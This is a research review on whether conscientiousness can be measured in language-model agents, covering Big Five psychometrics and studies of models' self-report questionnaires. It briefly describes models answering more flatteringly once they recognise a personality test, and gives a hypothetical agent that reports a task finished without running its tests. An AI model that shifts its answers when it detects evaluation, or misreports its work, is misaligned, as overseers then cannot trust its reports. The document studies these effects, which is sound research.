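# Is conscientiousness a measurable and meaningful trait in language model agents?

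## What is conscientiousness, and what would it mean for an AI agent to have it?

Conscientiousness is the tendency to plan ahead, keep order, finish what one starts, honor commitments and think before acting. It is one of the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists most often use to describe how people differ. The other four are openness (imagination and curiosity), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and compassion) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). Everyone has each trait to some degree, and a person's score on a trait is relative to other people's.

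Researchers have begun to apply the word "conscientiousness" to AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands or editing a document, to complete a task. Users talk about agents built on different models much as they talk about colleagues. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that users report differences in initiative, caution, verbosity and willingness to push back. Researchers have also given models the questionnaires that measure conscientiousness in humans. Neither the users' reports nor the questionnaire answers show that agents have the trait, because a user's impression may come from a single bad session, and a model trained on a great deal of text about diligent people can describe itself as diligent whether or not it is. The evidence needed depends on what a trait is, which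 psychologists have disagreed about since at least 1968.

### The facets

The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) is a widely used questionnaire of 60 statements, 12 of which are about conscientiousness. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the ratings add up to a score. The 12 statements are divided equally among three facets, or narrower components, of conscientiousness: organization, productiveness and responsibility. *New wine in an old bottle* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) describes organization as largely a matter of inhibition and productiveness as the more proactive side of the trait. Responsibility is how much other people can depend on someone.

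The BFI-2 has no separate facet for thinking before acting, a habit that matters a good deal for software that can delete files. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's older inventory does have one, called deliberation. According to *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity*, a later meta-analysis grouped deliberation with order and dutifulness.

| Facet | What it covers | Sample statement | An everyday act |
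|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Preference for order and structure | "Do things in an organized and systematic way" | Labeling the boxes before a house move |
| Productiveness | Work ethic, persistence toward goals | "Aim for efficiency and make sure to bring every undertaking to a successful conclusion" | Finishing a tax return instead of leaving it half done |
| Responsibility | Reliability, commitment to duties | "A reliable individual who consistently commands the trust of others" | Returning a borrowed drill on the promised day |
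| Deliberation | Thinking before acting | "I see myself as someone who is cautious" | Reading a lease before signing it |

The first three statements are English translations of items from the Chinese BFI-2, quoted in *How Conscientiousness Influences Prosocial Behavior Among Adolescents*. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the last as an example of a broad Big Five statement, and it fits deliberation reasonably well.

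Psychologists divide conscientiousness into facets in different ways. *Resilience as a Buffering Variable Between the Big Five Components and Factors* lists the recurring facets as orderliness, industriousness, responsibility and self-control. The facets also differ in how they relate to job performance. In one meta-analysis cited in *Testing Relations*, adding narrow facets to the overall conscientiousness score raised the explained variance in job performance by 1 to 24%, depending on the facet and the occupation. Being well organized was associated with better performance among skilled and semiskilled workers but worse performance among managers. An agent could likewise be strong on one facet and weak on another, for example by keeping an orderly task list but reporting a job as finished without having run the tests.

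### What the trait predicts in people

Psychologists care about conscientiousness largely because it predicts how people work. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) pooled 92 meta-analyses covering 175 variables, more than 2,500 studies and over 1.1 million participants. Conscientiousness had an effect in the desirable direction on 98% of the variables. The strongest effects were on variables such as motivation to reach goals, commitment, perseverance and restraint from counterproductive behavior. The link with performance was weaker in highly complex occupations, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to agents that write software or do research.

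The effect is broad but not large. Psychologists express it as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 in which 0 means that one quantity doesn't help predict the other. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021), a synthesis of 54 meta-analyses with about 555,000 participants, puts the correlation between conscientiousness and performance at .19 overall, .20 for jobs and .28 for academic work. The overall correlations for the other Big Five traits were all between −.13 and .13. The figures for conscientiousness may be too high. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) reanalyzed the largest collection of such data in personnel selection and concluded that publication bias, mainly the absence of small effects from journals, had inflated the correlation by around 30%, or about .06. That would bring a published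 .20 down to roughly .14.

A person's everyday behavior reflects a trait more directly than their job performance does. In 2010 psychologists published a checklist of conscientious behaviors and validated it against daily diaries. The behaviors grouped together in mostly the same way as the statements in trait questionnaires. The trait therefore seems to have a similar structure in behavior and in self-description, although predicting any particular act is much harder.

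Walter Mischel made this difficulty famous in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He and later critics argued that correlations between personality scores and behavior seldom exceed .30, or .40 at most, and that behavior is therefore too inconsistent for broad traits to describe people accurately. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* traces the two decades of argument that followed. Recent estimates are no higher. Kocielnik and colleagues say that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors in humans rarely exceed about .20. Jarrett (2018) reports that a German study of how people spend their days found effects of .1 to .2. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* summarizes another study, in which researchers selected from 200 everyday behaviors the ten most closely related to each trait. Even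 for these behaviors, the average correlations with the traits were only .18 to .36.

How we judge a model's description of itself depends on which of these numbers we use as the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues use about .30 as the human benchmark and attribute it to Mischel, but Mischel described .30 as a level that results seldom exceeded. For one trait and one kind of act, .10 to .20 seems a fairer expectation. A model whose self-description correlated .15 with its conduct would be doing about as well as people do.

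A correlation of this size still has some predictive value. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, a correlation of .40 yields a correct prediction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The chapter also reports that the famous experiments on how situations affect behavior, such as those on obedience and on bystanders who fail to help, found effects equivalent to a correlation of about .40 or less.

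### Why averages are easier to predict than single acts

In 1979, Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply to Mischel. On any one day, a person's punctuality depends on traffic, sleep and what the boss has asked for. Over many days these influences tend to cancel out, leaving the person's typical level.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates *r* with behavior on any single occasion, and behavior on any two occasions correlates *s*. Averaging over *k* occasions leaves the covariance between score and behavior as it was, while the variance of the behavior shrinks to (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)/*k* of its single-occasion value. The score therefore correlates with the average at

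*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

If *r* and *s* are both .20, the correlation is .20 for one day and .39 for a fortnight. With longer observation, it approaches a limit of *r*/√*s*, about .45. Averaging removes noise from the behavior, but it cannot correct for a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

Real data roughly fit this pattern. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, 74 people reported on themselves repeatedly over several weeks. Their trait conscientiousness correlated .44 with the average of their momentary conscientiousness. For agreeableness, the correlation was .18 and not statistically significant, so averaging does not guarantee a gain. The same people supplied the trait and momentary ratings, which probably raised the .44 correlation.

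William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher found that trait scores predicted how people behaved in general, but, as *How Stable, Really* reports, one person's behavior varied more from moment to moment than people varied from each other. Traits imply relative consistency. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party is probably also the most talkative person in the queue. Similarly, an agent that plans a lot when writing code and very little when answering a customer could still plan more than another agent in both settings.

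Running an agent four hundred times is routine, while following a person through four hundred working days is close to impossible. In studies of people, noise in single acts can explain why conscientiousness scores correlate only weakly with behavior. That explanation is much less plausible if agents' scores correlate weakly with their average behavior over hundreds of runs.

### A summary of acts, or a cause of them

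Even if an agent's averages hold steady, the trait could be either just a name for those averages or something in the agent that produces them.

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, defend the more modest reading. In their example, saying that Mary is arrogant means that over some period she has performed many arrogant acts relative to a norm. The statement summarizes her conduct and can be used to predict it, as an insurer's tables are used to predict claims, but it does not explain it. They compare a trait to the brittleness of glass. A glass's molecular structure explains why it shatters, and saying that it shattered because it was brittle only restates what happened. Some philosophers disagree and identify brittleness with the molecular bonding itself.

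In 2004, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A conscientiousness score would then be valid only if something real in the respondent, not just a pattern in their recorded behavior, caused the score to vary.

Applying the summary view to an agent requires a list of conscientious acts, a count of them over many runs, and other agents to supply the norm. Making the list is harder than it sounds. Buss and Craik had students name acts that exemplified each of six social traits, such as dominance and agreeableness, and trimmed the answers to 100 acts per trait. Panels of 29 to 79 judges then rated how good an example each act was. The averaged ratings were dependable, with reliabilities of .77 for agreeableness and .95 or more for the rest, but any two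 judges agreed only modestly, at .12 to .44 on average. The boundaries between traits were also unclear. "I arrived on time for the meeting" was rated a marginal act of agreeableness, though many people would call it conscientious. Someone who wants to count an agent's conscientious acts has to settle the same kind of question, such as whether writing a to-do list counts if the agent never looks at the list again.

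The causal view also requires an internal state of the model that affects planning, checking and following instructions together, so that changing that state would shift all three. Consistent behavior alone cannot establish that such a state exists. A developer might train a model to write plans and separately train it to run tests, and the model would then look conscientious in both respects without a common cause. Evidence for a common cause has to come from interventions such as activation steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs and see which behaviors change.

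An agent's past acts are enough to predict how it will do more of the same work. But anyone who expects a careful coding agent to be careful with a hospital's appointment system is assuming that conscientiousness is closer to a cause of the agent's behavior than a record of it.

### What counts as evidence about an agent

It is harder to say whose trait is being measured in an agent than in a person, because an agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, and a loop in which to act. If the harness requires every model to write a plan before touching any file, every model will look organized. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the effects of harness and task statistically and subtract them before comparing models.

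Their data are trajectories, which are full records of single runs. Each trajectory is made up of steps, each containing one model output (its reasoning, its message and any tool calls) and what the tools returned. They gathered 345,667 trajectories and analyzed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

Personality psychologists sort evidence into four types, and each has some counterpart in agents. Self-reports are people's descriptions of themselves or, for a model, its ratings of questionnaire statements. Informant ratings come from people who know the person; in AI research, they usually come from a second model that reads a conversation and rates the first model. Behavioral data record what a person or agent does. Life outcomes are results that accumulate over time, such as grades or employment history. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent might be how often a project's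 maintainers accept its changes or later have to undo them.

Self-reports are the easiest of these to collect, which explains their popularity. Informants can judge only what appears in the conversation they see. Behavioral data on humans have always been scarce, and people act differently when they know someone is watching. Agent trajectories are plentiful, complete and replayable, so researchers can study agents' behavior better than they have ever studied people's. But trajectories still need interpretation. Zhao and colleagues had a language model label the kind of act in each step, so their behavioral data also include a judge's opinion.

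Researchers also disagree about what counts as behavior. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 20 patterns, including the three BFI-2 facets and lack of premeditation (roughly the reverse of deliberation), into 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible courses of action. For organization, the model chooses between adapting a loose arrangement as it goes and setting up stable categories first. Such a choice is closer to behavior than a self-rating is, but not as close as a trajectory in which the agent has to do the sorting itself, over forty steps, while attending to other things.

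### The measurement terms

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Liu and colleagues split their scenarios into halves and found that the two halves gave a model nearly the same profile, with an average correlation of .933. High reliability does not show what the score means, because a model that answered "agree" to every statement would be perfectly reliable.

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the attribute it is named after. Grit is a cautionary example from research on humans. Psychologists promoted it as a distinct predictor of success, but Schmidt and colleagues tested 1,244 people and found the perseverance half of the grit scale almost indistinguishable from productiveness, a facet of conscientiousness in the BFI-2. Similarly, a "carefulness" score that counted words like "verify" in an agent's messages might measure writing style instead.

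Predictive validity is how well a score predicts relevant behavior measured separately. A conscientiousness questionnaire would have predictive validity if models with higher scores also ran their code's tests more often before declaring a task complete.

Correlations between self-ratings and behavior come in two kinds. A within-model correlation compares runs of a single model. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under about 54 conditions that differed in random seed, system prompt wording and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. They then tested whether a model behaved more cautiously in the conditions where it described itself as more cautious. A between-model correlation gives each model one average score per measure and tests whether models that rate themselves higher also act more carefully. Either correlation can exist without the other. For example,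 ranking ten models by how careful they say they are might give the same order as ranking them by how much they check, even if small changes in a single model's self-rating don't predict its behavior. The human benchmarks come mostly from comparisons between people, so the between-model correlation is their closer counterpart.

### Three claims

The claim that an agent is conscientious can mean any of three things, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported the others.

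One claim is that agents differ reliably in how they work. This is true if a model's habits of planning or checking recur from run to run, and if models rank in roughly the same order on those habits when the task and the harness change.

Another claim is that these differences form one trait. This would be true only if agents that plan more also check their work more, keep their commitments better and pause more often when an instruction is unclear. If those habits are unrelated across models, each may still be worth measuring, but "conscientiousness" would be the wrong name for the collection.

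The remaining claim is that questionnaires detect the trait. This can be false even if agents have the trait, because how a model rates statements about itself may have little to do with how it works through a task. A model can also answer a conscientiousness questionnaire consistently without behaving consistently in its work.

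## What do models say about their own conscientiousness, and how stable are the answers?

Chat models generally rate themselves as more conscientious than people rate themselves. But the same model can look ordinary or exceptionally diligent depending on the response options, the language and the number of statements in each prompt.

### How a model takes the test

Researchers send the model a prompt with an instruction, a statement and a rating scale. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) collects three formats that other teams had used. One has lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another has options numbered from 1 (very much like me) to 5 (not like me at all). In the third, the model is told to reply with a number from 1 to 5, where 1 means agree. A program then finds the letter or number in the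 reply and converts it to points.

The researcher also has to decide whether to present the statements in one conversation. If they do, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to. *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) attributes skewed results in past work to each answer building on the previous one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) avoided this problem in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* by giving 56 models each statement in a separate conversation.

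Most researchers repeat the whole test, often five to thirty times per model. They report the average score and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far scores typically fall from the average. Repetition works better with models than with people, because people would remember their earlier answers.

Some replies contain no usable rating. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in Chinese and in English. Even after retries, 22% of the conscientiousness items, or about two of the ten in the questionnaire, received no valid answer. Some of the invalid replies were refusals or formatting errors. In others, the model treated the statement as not applying to it, which is reasonable when the statement is about household chores.

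Researchers handle missing or invalid answers differently. Shao and colleagues analyze them as a result. Meyer and colleagues restricted the open models' output to valid ratings, so those models couldn't decline. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, discard an entire run if any reply is invalid. A model that often declines could get a different score under each policy.

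### Scoring the nine statements

The BFI-44, a 44-statement version of the Big Five Inventory, has nine statements about conscientiousness. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates it on the same five-point scale as in the BFI-2. Five statements describe a conscientious person, and four, called reverse-keyed, describe the opposite. The researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6 before averaging, so strongly disagreeing with being lazy counts as a 5.

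| Statement | Keying | Points if the answer is always 4 | Most flattering answer | Points for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a thorough job | Positive | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Can be somewhat careless | Reversed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Is a reliable worker | Positive | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be disorganized | Reversed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Tends to be lazy | Reversed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Perseveres until the task is finished | Positive | 4 | 5 | 5 |
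| Does things efficiently | Positive | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Makes plans and follows through with them | Positive | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Is easily distracted | Reversed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | | **3.11** | | **5.00** |

A model that answers 4 to every statement scores 28 points, an average of 3.11. A constant answer of *k* gives an average of (24 + *k*)/9, which ranges from 2.78 to 3.22. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, therefore leaves the score close to the midpoint of 3. If all nine statements were positive, the average would equal *k*, which can be anything from 1 to 5. Acquiescence also shows in the raw answers, because a respondent who agrees to being both thorough and careless probably isn't responding to the content.

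Reverse keying does not protect against social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model that always picks the flattering answer gives five 5s and four 1s, just as an honest and extremely diligent worker would, and scores a perfect 5.00.

Meyer and colleagues use two formulas to separate a respondent's apparent trait level from its response bias, meaning a pull toward one end of the scale whatever the statement. Let *F* be the average rating of the positive statements and *R* the average rating of the reversed ones, before any subtraction. Then:

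trait estimate = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

For the model that always answers 4, the trait estimate is 3 and the response bias is +1. For the model that always gives the most flattering answer, *F* is 5 and *R* is 1, so the trait estimate is 5 and the response bias is 0. The trait estimate therefore includes social desirability bias, and arithmetic on these nine answers can't remove it.

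### Agreement regardless of content

Acquiescence is a large problem when researchers compare models with each other. If respondents differ mainly in how conscientious they are, those who agree more with the positive statements should agree less with the reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern among 20,993 people who took a 300-statement Big Five inventory, with a correlation of −.74 for conscientiousness. Among their 56 models the correlation was +.64, so models that agreed more strongly with descriptions of diligence also tended to agree more strongly with descriptions of its opposite.

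Five of the models gave the same number for every statement in the inventory, but leaving them out lowered the correlation only to +.57. Across the Big Five, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

Forty-six of the 56 models were open, and some had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), so the figures describe a broad population more than the strongest systems. The ten proprietary models showed the same positive pattern more weakly, but ten is too few to conclude much more.

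### Typical scores

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory for each of three OpenAI models. The average conscientiousness score was 4.06 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 4.12 for GPT-4o and 4.69 for GPT-5, compared with 3.55 (SD 0.73) for people. GPT-5 therefore scored about 1.6 SDs above the human average. Its score is equivalent to about 42 out of 45 points on the nine conscientiousness statements in the BFI-44, close to the flattering pattern in the table.

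The scores varied little from run to run, with SDs of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.16. The human SD of 0.73 is not directly comparable because it measures differences between people, not changes in one person's answers. GPT-5's small spread may be partly a ceiling effect, since its average score of 4.69 leaves little room to rise.

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, with 70 people. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) summarizes the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers questioned each model ten times in German, using rating scales and open-ended questions. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles were fairly stable across repetitions. Ten human raters then scored the written self-descriptions and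 rated the models' texts higher than the people's on every trait they assessed. The models therefore described themselves favorably in free text as well as on rating scales. However, the raters saw only these self-descriptions, not any work the models had done.

Shao and colleagues likewise found comparatively high conscientiousness in most of the nine models they tested. Conscientiousness was also one of the traits that best distinguished the models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite differed markedly on it. Each model's answers were so repeatable that the researchers could identify the model from its response pattern.

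This is compatible with the finding that differences between models are mostly response bias, because a model's tendency to agree can recur from run to run just as a trait would.

A score that repeats within one experiment may still change later. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* describes a study that tested models on more than one occasion. Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini. Where the answers agreed reasonably well, conscientiousness was again high.

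### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, and developers usually add training on human preferences. This later training might produce the high conscientiousness scores.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. They collected 27 outputs for every statement, from three runs at each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The tuned models scored significantly higher on openness and agreeableness and significantly lower on neuroticism. They also scored slightly lower on conscientiousness, but this estimated difference was not significant (*p* = .089). Their conscientiousness scores were significantly less variable than those of the base models (*p* = .006).

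The result on the level of conscientiousness is weaker evidence than it looks. Han and colleagues used all the traits in one regression to predict whether a model was tuned, so the conscientiousness estimate reflects only what that trait adds to the prediction beyond the others. If tuning raised several desirable traits together, the openness estimate could reflect most of the change. The study also had only six pairs of small models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

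The drop in variability is easier to interpret, though it may have little to do with personality. Base models often treat a questionnaire as text to continue, and Gupta and colleagues found that they tended to add more questions instead of answering. Learning to reply in the requested format would by itself make the scores less erratic.

Han and colleagues gave the models a second questionnaire, on self-regulation, which covers self-control and goal-directed behavior. Conscientiousness scores predicted self-regulation scores before tuning (a coefficient of 7.62) and after it (12.32). The confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the relationship strengthened for conscientiousness in particular.

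### Wording and the order of options

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models 60 statements per trait in each of the three formats, and then repeated the test with the options or the scale reversed. They set the temperature almost to zero, so chance played little part. ChatGPT's average conscientiousness scores were:

| Format | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.35 | 4.05 |
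| Numbered options | 3.30 | 3.62 |
| Plain number from 1 to 5 | 2.53 | 3.53 |

ChatGPT looked either highly conscientious or below average, depending on the format. Across all five traits, differences between formats were statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT and 19 of 30 for the largest Llama 2 model. People's scores, by contrast, barely change when researchers reverse the options.

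In all six conditions, ChatGPT's neuroticism score was within 0.13 of its conscientiousness score, which makes the figures hard to read as changes in self-description. In the later OpenAI comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.06 for conscientiousness and 1.96 for neuroticism, a gap one would expect from a chat assistant. Gupta and colleagues' averages probably reflect how ChatGPT used the response options more than how it described its work. That still supports their conclusion that the scores were unreliable, and it matches the response bias that Meyer and colleagues later measured.

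These are old models, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. Tosato and colleagues used a model to help write 100 rewordings of each statement, then checked them by hand. In models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording made answers vary more than shuffling the questions did. Only four models were that large, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether models would give steadier answers if the statements in human questionnaires were adapted to suit them. They replaced "Is depressed, blue", for example, with "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted statements varied about as much as answers to the originals.

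### Question order, conversation history and reasoning

Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of question order by presenting the BFI-44 and a 27-question survey of darker traits in 250 random orders. They asked the questions one at a time within a single conversation, at temperature 0. At that setting a model gives much the same answer to the same text, so most of the variation had to come from differences in the earlier questions and answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

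Averaging reduces some of this noise. If the nine conscientiousness answers varied independently, an SD of 0.3 per question would become 0.1 for the score, and if they all rose and fell together, it would stay at 0.3. The true figure is probably between these, but the published SDs pool all 71 statements, so they don't show where. Variation of that size would not hide a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it could easily change the ranking of models that score within a tenth of a point of each other.

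When earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, answers varied much more in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less in the four larger models. Perhaps large models can use their earlier answers to stay consistent, while in small models whatever came up first disrupts later answers.

Step-by-step reasoning before each answer usually made ratings more variable. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning. Turning reasoning on also increased variability in the Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude families, each taken as a group. The Claude group included Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run, which leads it to a different rating.

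The average score seems to change much less. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that varying reasoning effort and temperature altered the spread of scores but left the averages largely unchanged. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) tested six models on the BFI-2 at several temperatures and found that temperature mainly affected neuroticism and extraversion. For conscientiousness, a researcher can deal with both sources of noise by running the test more times.

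### Language

Changing the language of a questionnaire can shift a model's average score, and more runs don't correct for this. In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave the BFI-2 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese. They also tested Le Chat in French. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026) reports that several models' profiles differed between languages.

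Shao and colleagues found that switching language could raise a model's score on one trait and lower it on another. Agreeableness and emotional stability tended to be lower in Chinese than in English. They don't list a consistent direction for conscientiousness, so language may affect conscientiousness scores differently across models.

Missing answers complicate these comparisons. Every model left more statements unanswered in English than in Chinese, and Kimi-K2 left 34% unanswered in English and 6% in Chinese. A model's scores in the two languages may therefore be based on different statements. If the missing answers are mostly to reversed statements, the remaining ones no longer cancel out a tendency to agree regardless of content.

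ChatGPT's answers apparently also depend on who seems to be asking, so translation can't be the whole explanation. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes research in which the model's profile shifted in line with national stereotypes when it talked in English with speakers from different countries.

### When a model recognizes the test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many statements from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire they put in each prompt, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with one statement per prompt to 4.20 with twenty. That rise is 1.42 standard deviations of human scores, the largest shift among the five traits, and would take an average person to about the 92nd percentile.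 Openness, extraversion and agreeableness also rose, and neuroticism fell.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing the test. When shown five random statements and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. In another check, the researchers gave GPT-4 one statement per prompt and told it that it was completing a Big Five survey. This moved its scores about as much as putting five statements in one prompt. A single-statement prompt contains no earlier answers to stay consistent with, so consistency alone can't explain the effect.

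Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, doesn't explain the effect either. With every statement in the questionnaire reversed, larger batches still moved GPT-4's scores toward the desirable end, whereas greater agreement would have moved them away from it. The average shift across the five traits was 0.54 human standard deviations, compared with 1.22 for the standard version. The effect also persisted with paraphrased questions, random question order and temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

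A model can give flattering answers about itself without wanting to look good. People publish many flattering responses when they write about taking personality tests or share sample answers for job applicants. A model trained on this text is more likely to give similar responses when a prompt resembles such a test. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how common a questionnaire is in training data, and the Big Five is very common.

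Their result makes it harder to say what a model's "normal" score is. GPT-4 scored 3.25 with isolated statements, which is close to the midpoint of the scale. Meyer and colleagues also isolated every statement and found that their models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. Some of the high conscientiousness scores in other studies may therefore come from presenting many statements together. But isolated statements don't give a neutral measurement, because with so little context, a rating near 3 may just be a noncommittal answer.

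### Larger and newer models

Tosato and colleagues found that larger models vary less in their answers to the same question, though the variation is still not negligible. Larger models also rate themselves as more conscientious, which puts their scores closer to the top of the scale, so part of the added stability may again be a ceiling effect.

Acquiescence falls more slowly with model size. Among the open models that Meyer and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of response bias was between −.14 and −.25 depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased, and on conscientiousness their typical response bias matched that of the median person. That comparison favors the models, because a single person's figure includes random noise. The proprietary models were still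 more biased than the average human response.

Recent models still answer differently in different languages, but the size of the difference varies. Of the nine models that Shao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 had the most similar profiles in Chinese and English, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 were among those whose profiles differed more. A larger model can leave more statements unanswered than a smaller one from the same family. GPT-5.4 left 11% of all statements unanswered and GPT-5.4-mini left 5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash left 17% and Flash-Lite left 2%.

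Social desirability bias increased with model capability, at least up to early 2024. When Salecha and colleagues compared one statement per prompt with ten, the average shift across traits was 0.48 human standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4, and 0.18 for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3. GPT-5's score of 4.69 is consistent with that trend continuing, but a model that had become more diligent and described itself accurately could get the same score.

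## Do conscientiousness questions measure one distinct trait in models?

People's answers to conscientiousness questions correlate with each other and are mostly independent of their answers about kindness or worry. Models' answers usually lack this pattern. The main exception is in studies where one model plays many characters, but those studies are better evidence of how well the model plays characters than of its own habits.

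### Factor analysis and measurement invariance

People who call themselves thorough usually also say that they finish what they start, but knowing that someone is thorough doesn't help much in guessing whether they like parties. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations between all the statements in a questionnaire. A statement's loading measures how strongly it is linked to a factor. In a good Big Five questionnaire, the conscientiousness statements all load highly on one factor and near zero on the other four. Reverse-keyed statements, such as "tends to be lazy", load on that factor with the opposite sign.

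Exploratory factor analysis groups statements based on the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which statements belong to which factor, then checks how closely that grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) is one measure of this match. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least .95.

A questionnaire that passes these checks in one population may fail in another. Measurement invariance means that it works the same way in both, so that two respondents with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average, whichever population they belong to. A simple version of the idea is

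answer = *a* + *λ* × trait + noise,

where *λ* is the loading and *a* is a baseline. If *λ* is equal in both populations (metric invariance), a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in answers. If *a* is equal too (scalar invariance), the researcher can also compare the two populations' averages. GPT-5's average conscientiousness score of 4.69 and the human average of 3.55 are comparable only if scalar invariance holds. If invariance fails between people and models, according to *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed for AI, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, assuming they have one.

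### Why a reliable scale may not be a distinct one

Many researchers skip factor analysis and report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the statements on one scale agree with each other. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* between pairs,

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For the nine conscientiousness statements in the BFI-44, an *r* of .5 gives an alpha of 4.5/5 = .90, well above the .70 that researchers usually accept.

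Suppose that all of a model's answers depend on one tendency to describe a good assistant, someone diligent, kind, calm, curious and sociable. Suppose also that, after reverse scoring and with neuroticism scored as calmness, any two statements in the inventory correlate .5, even from different scales. Every nine-statement scale then has an alpha of .90, but any two of these scales also correlate .90 with each other. If the scales measured separate traits, statements from different scales might correlate only .1, but alpha would still be .90 as long as statements within each scale correlated .5.

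| | One "good assistant" tendency | Separate traits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between statements on the same scale | .50 | .50 |
| Correlation between statements on different scales | .50 | .10 |
| Alpha of each scale | .90 | .90 |
| Correlation between two scales | .90 | .18 |

The results of the largest comparison of models look more like the "good assistant" column. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or higher. Two scales that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so the second adds little information to the first. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

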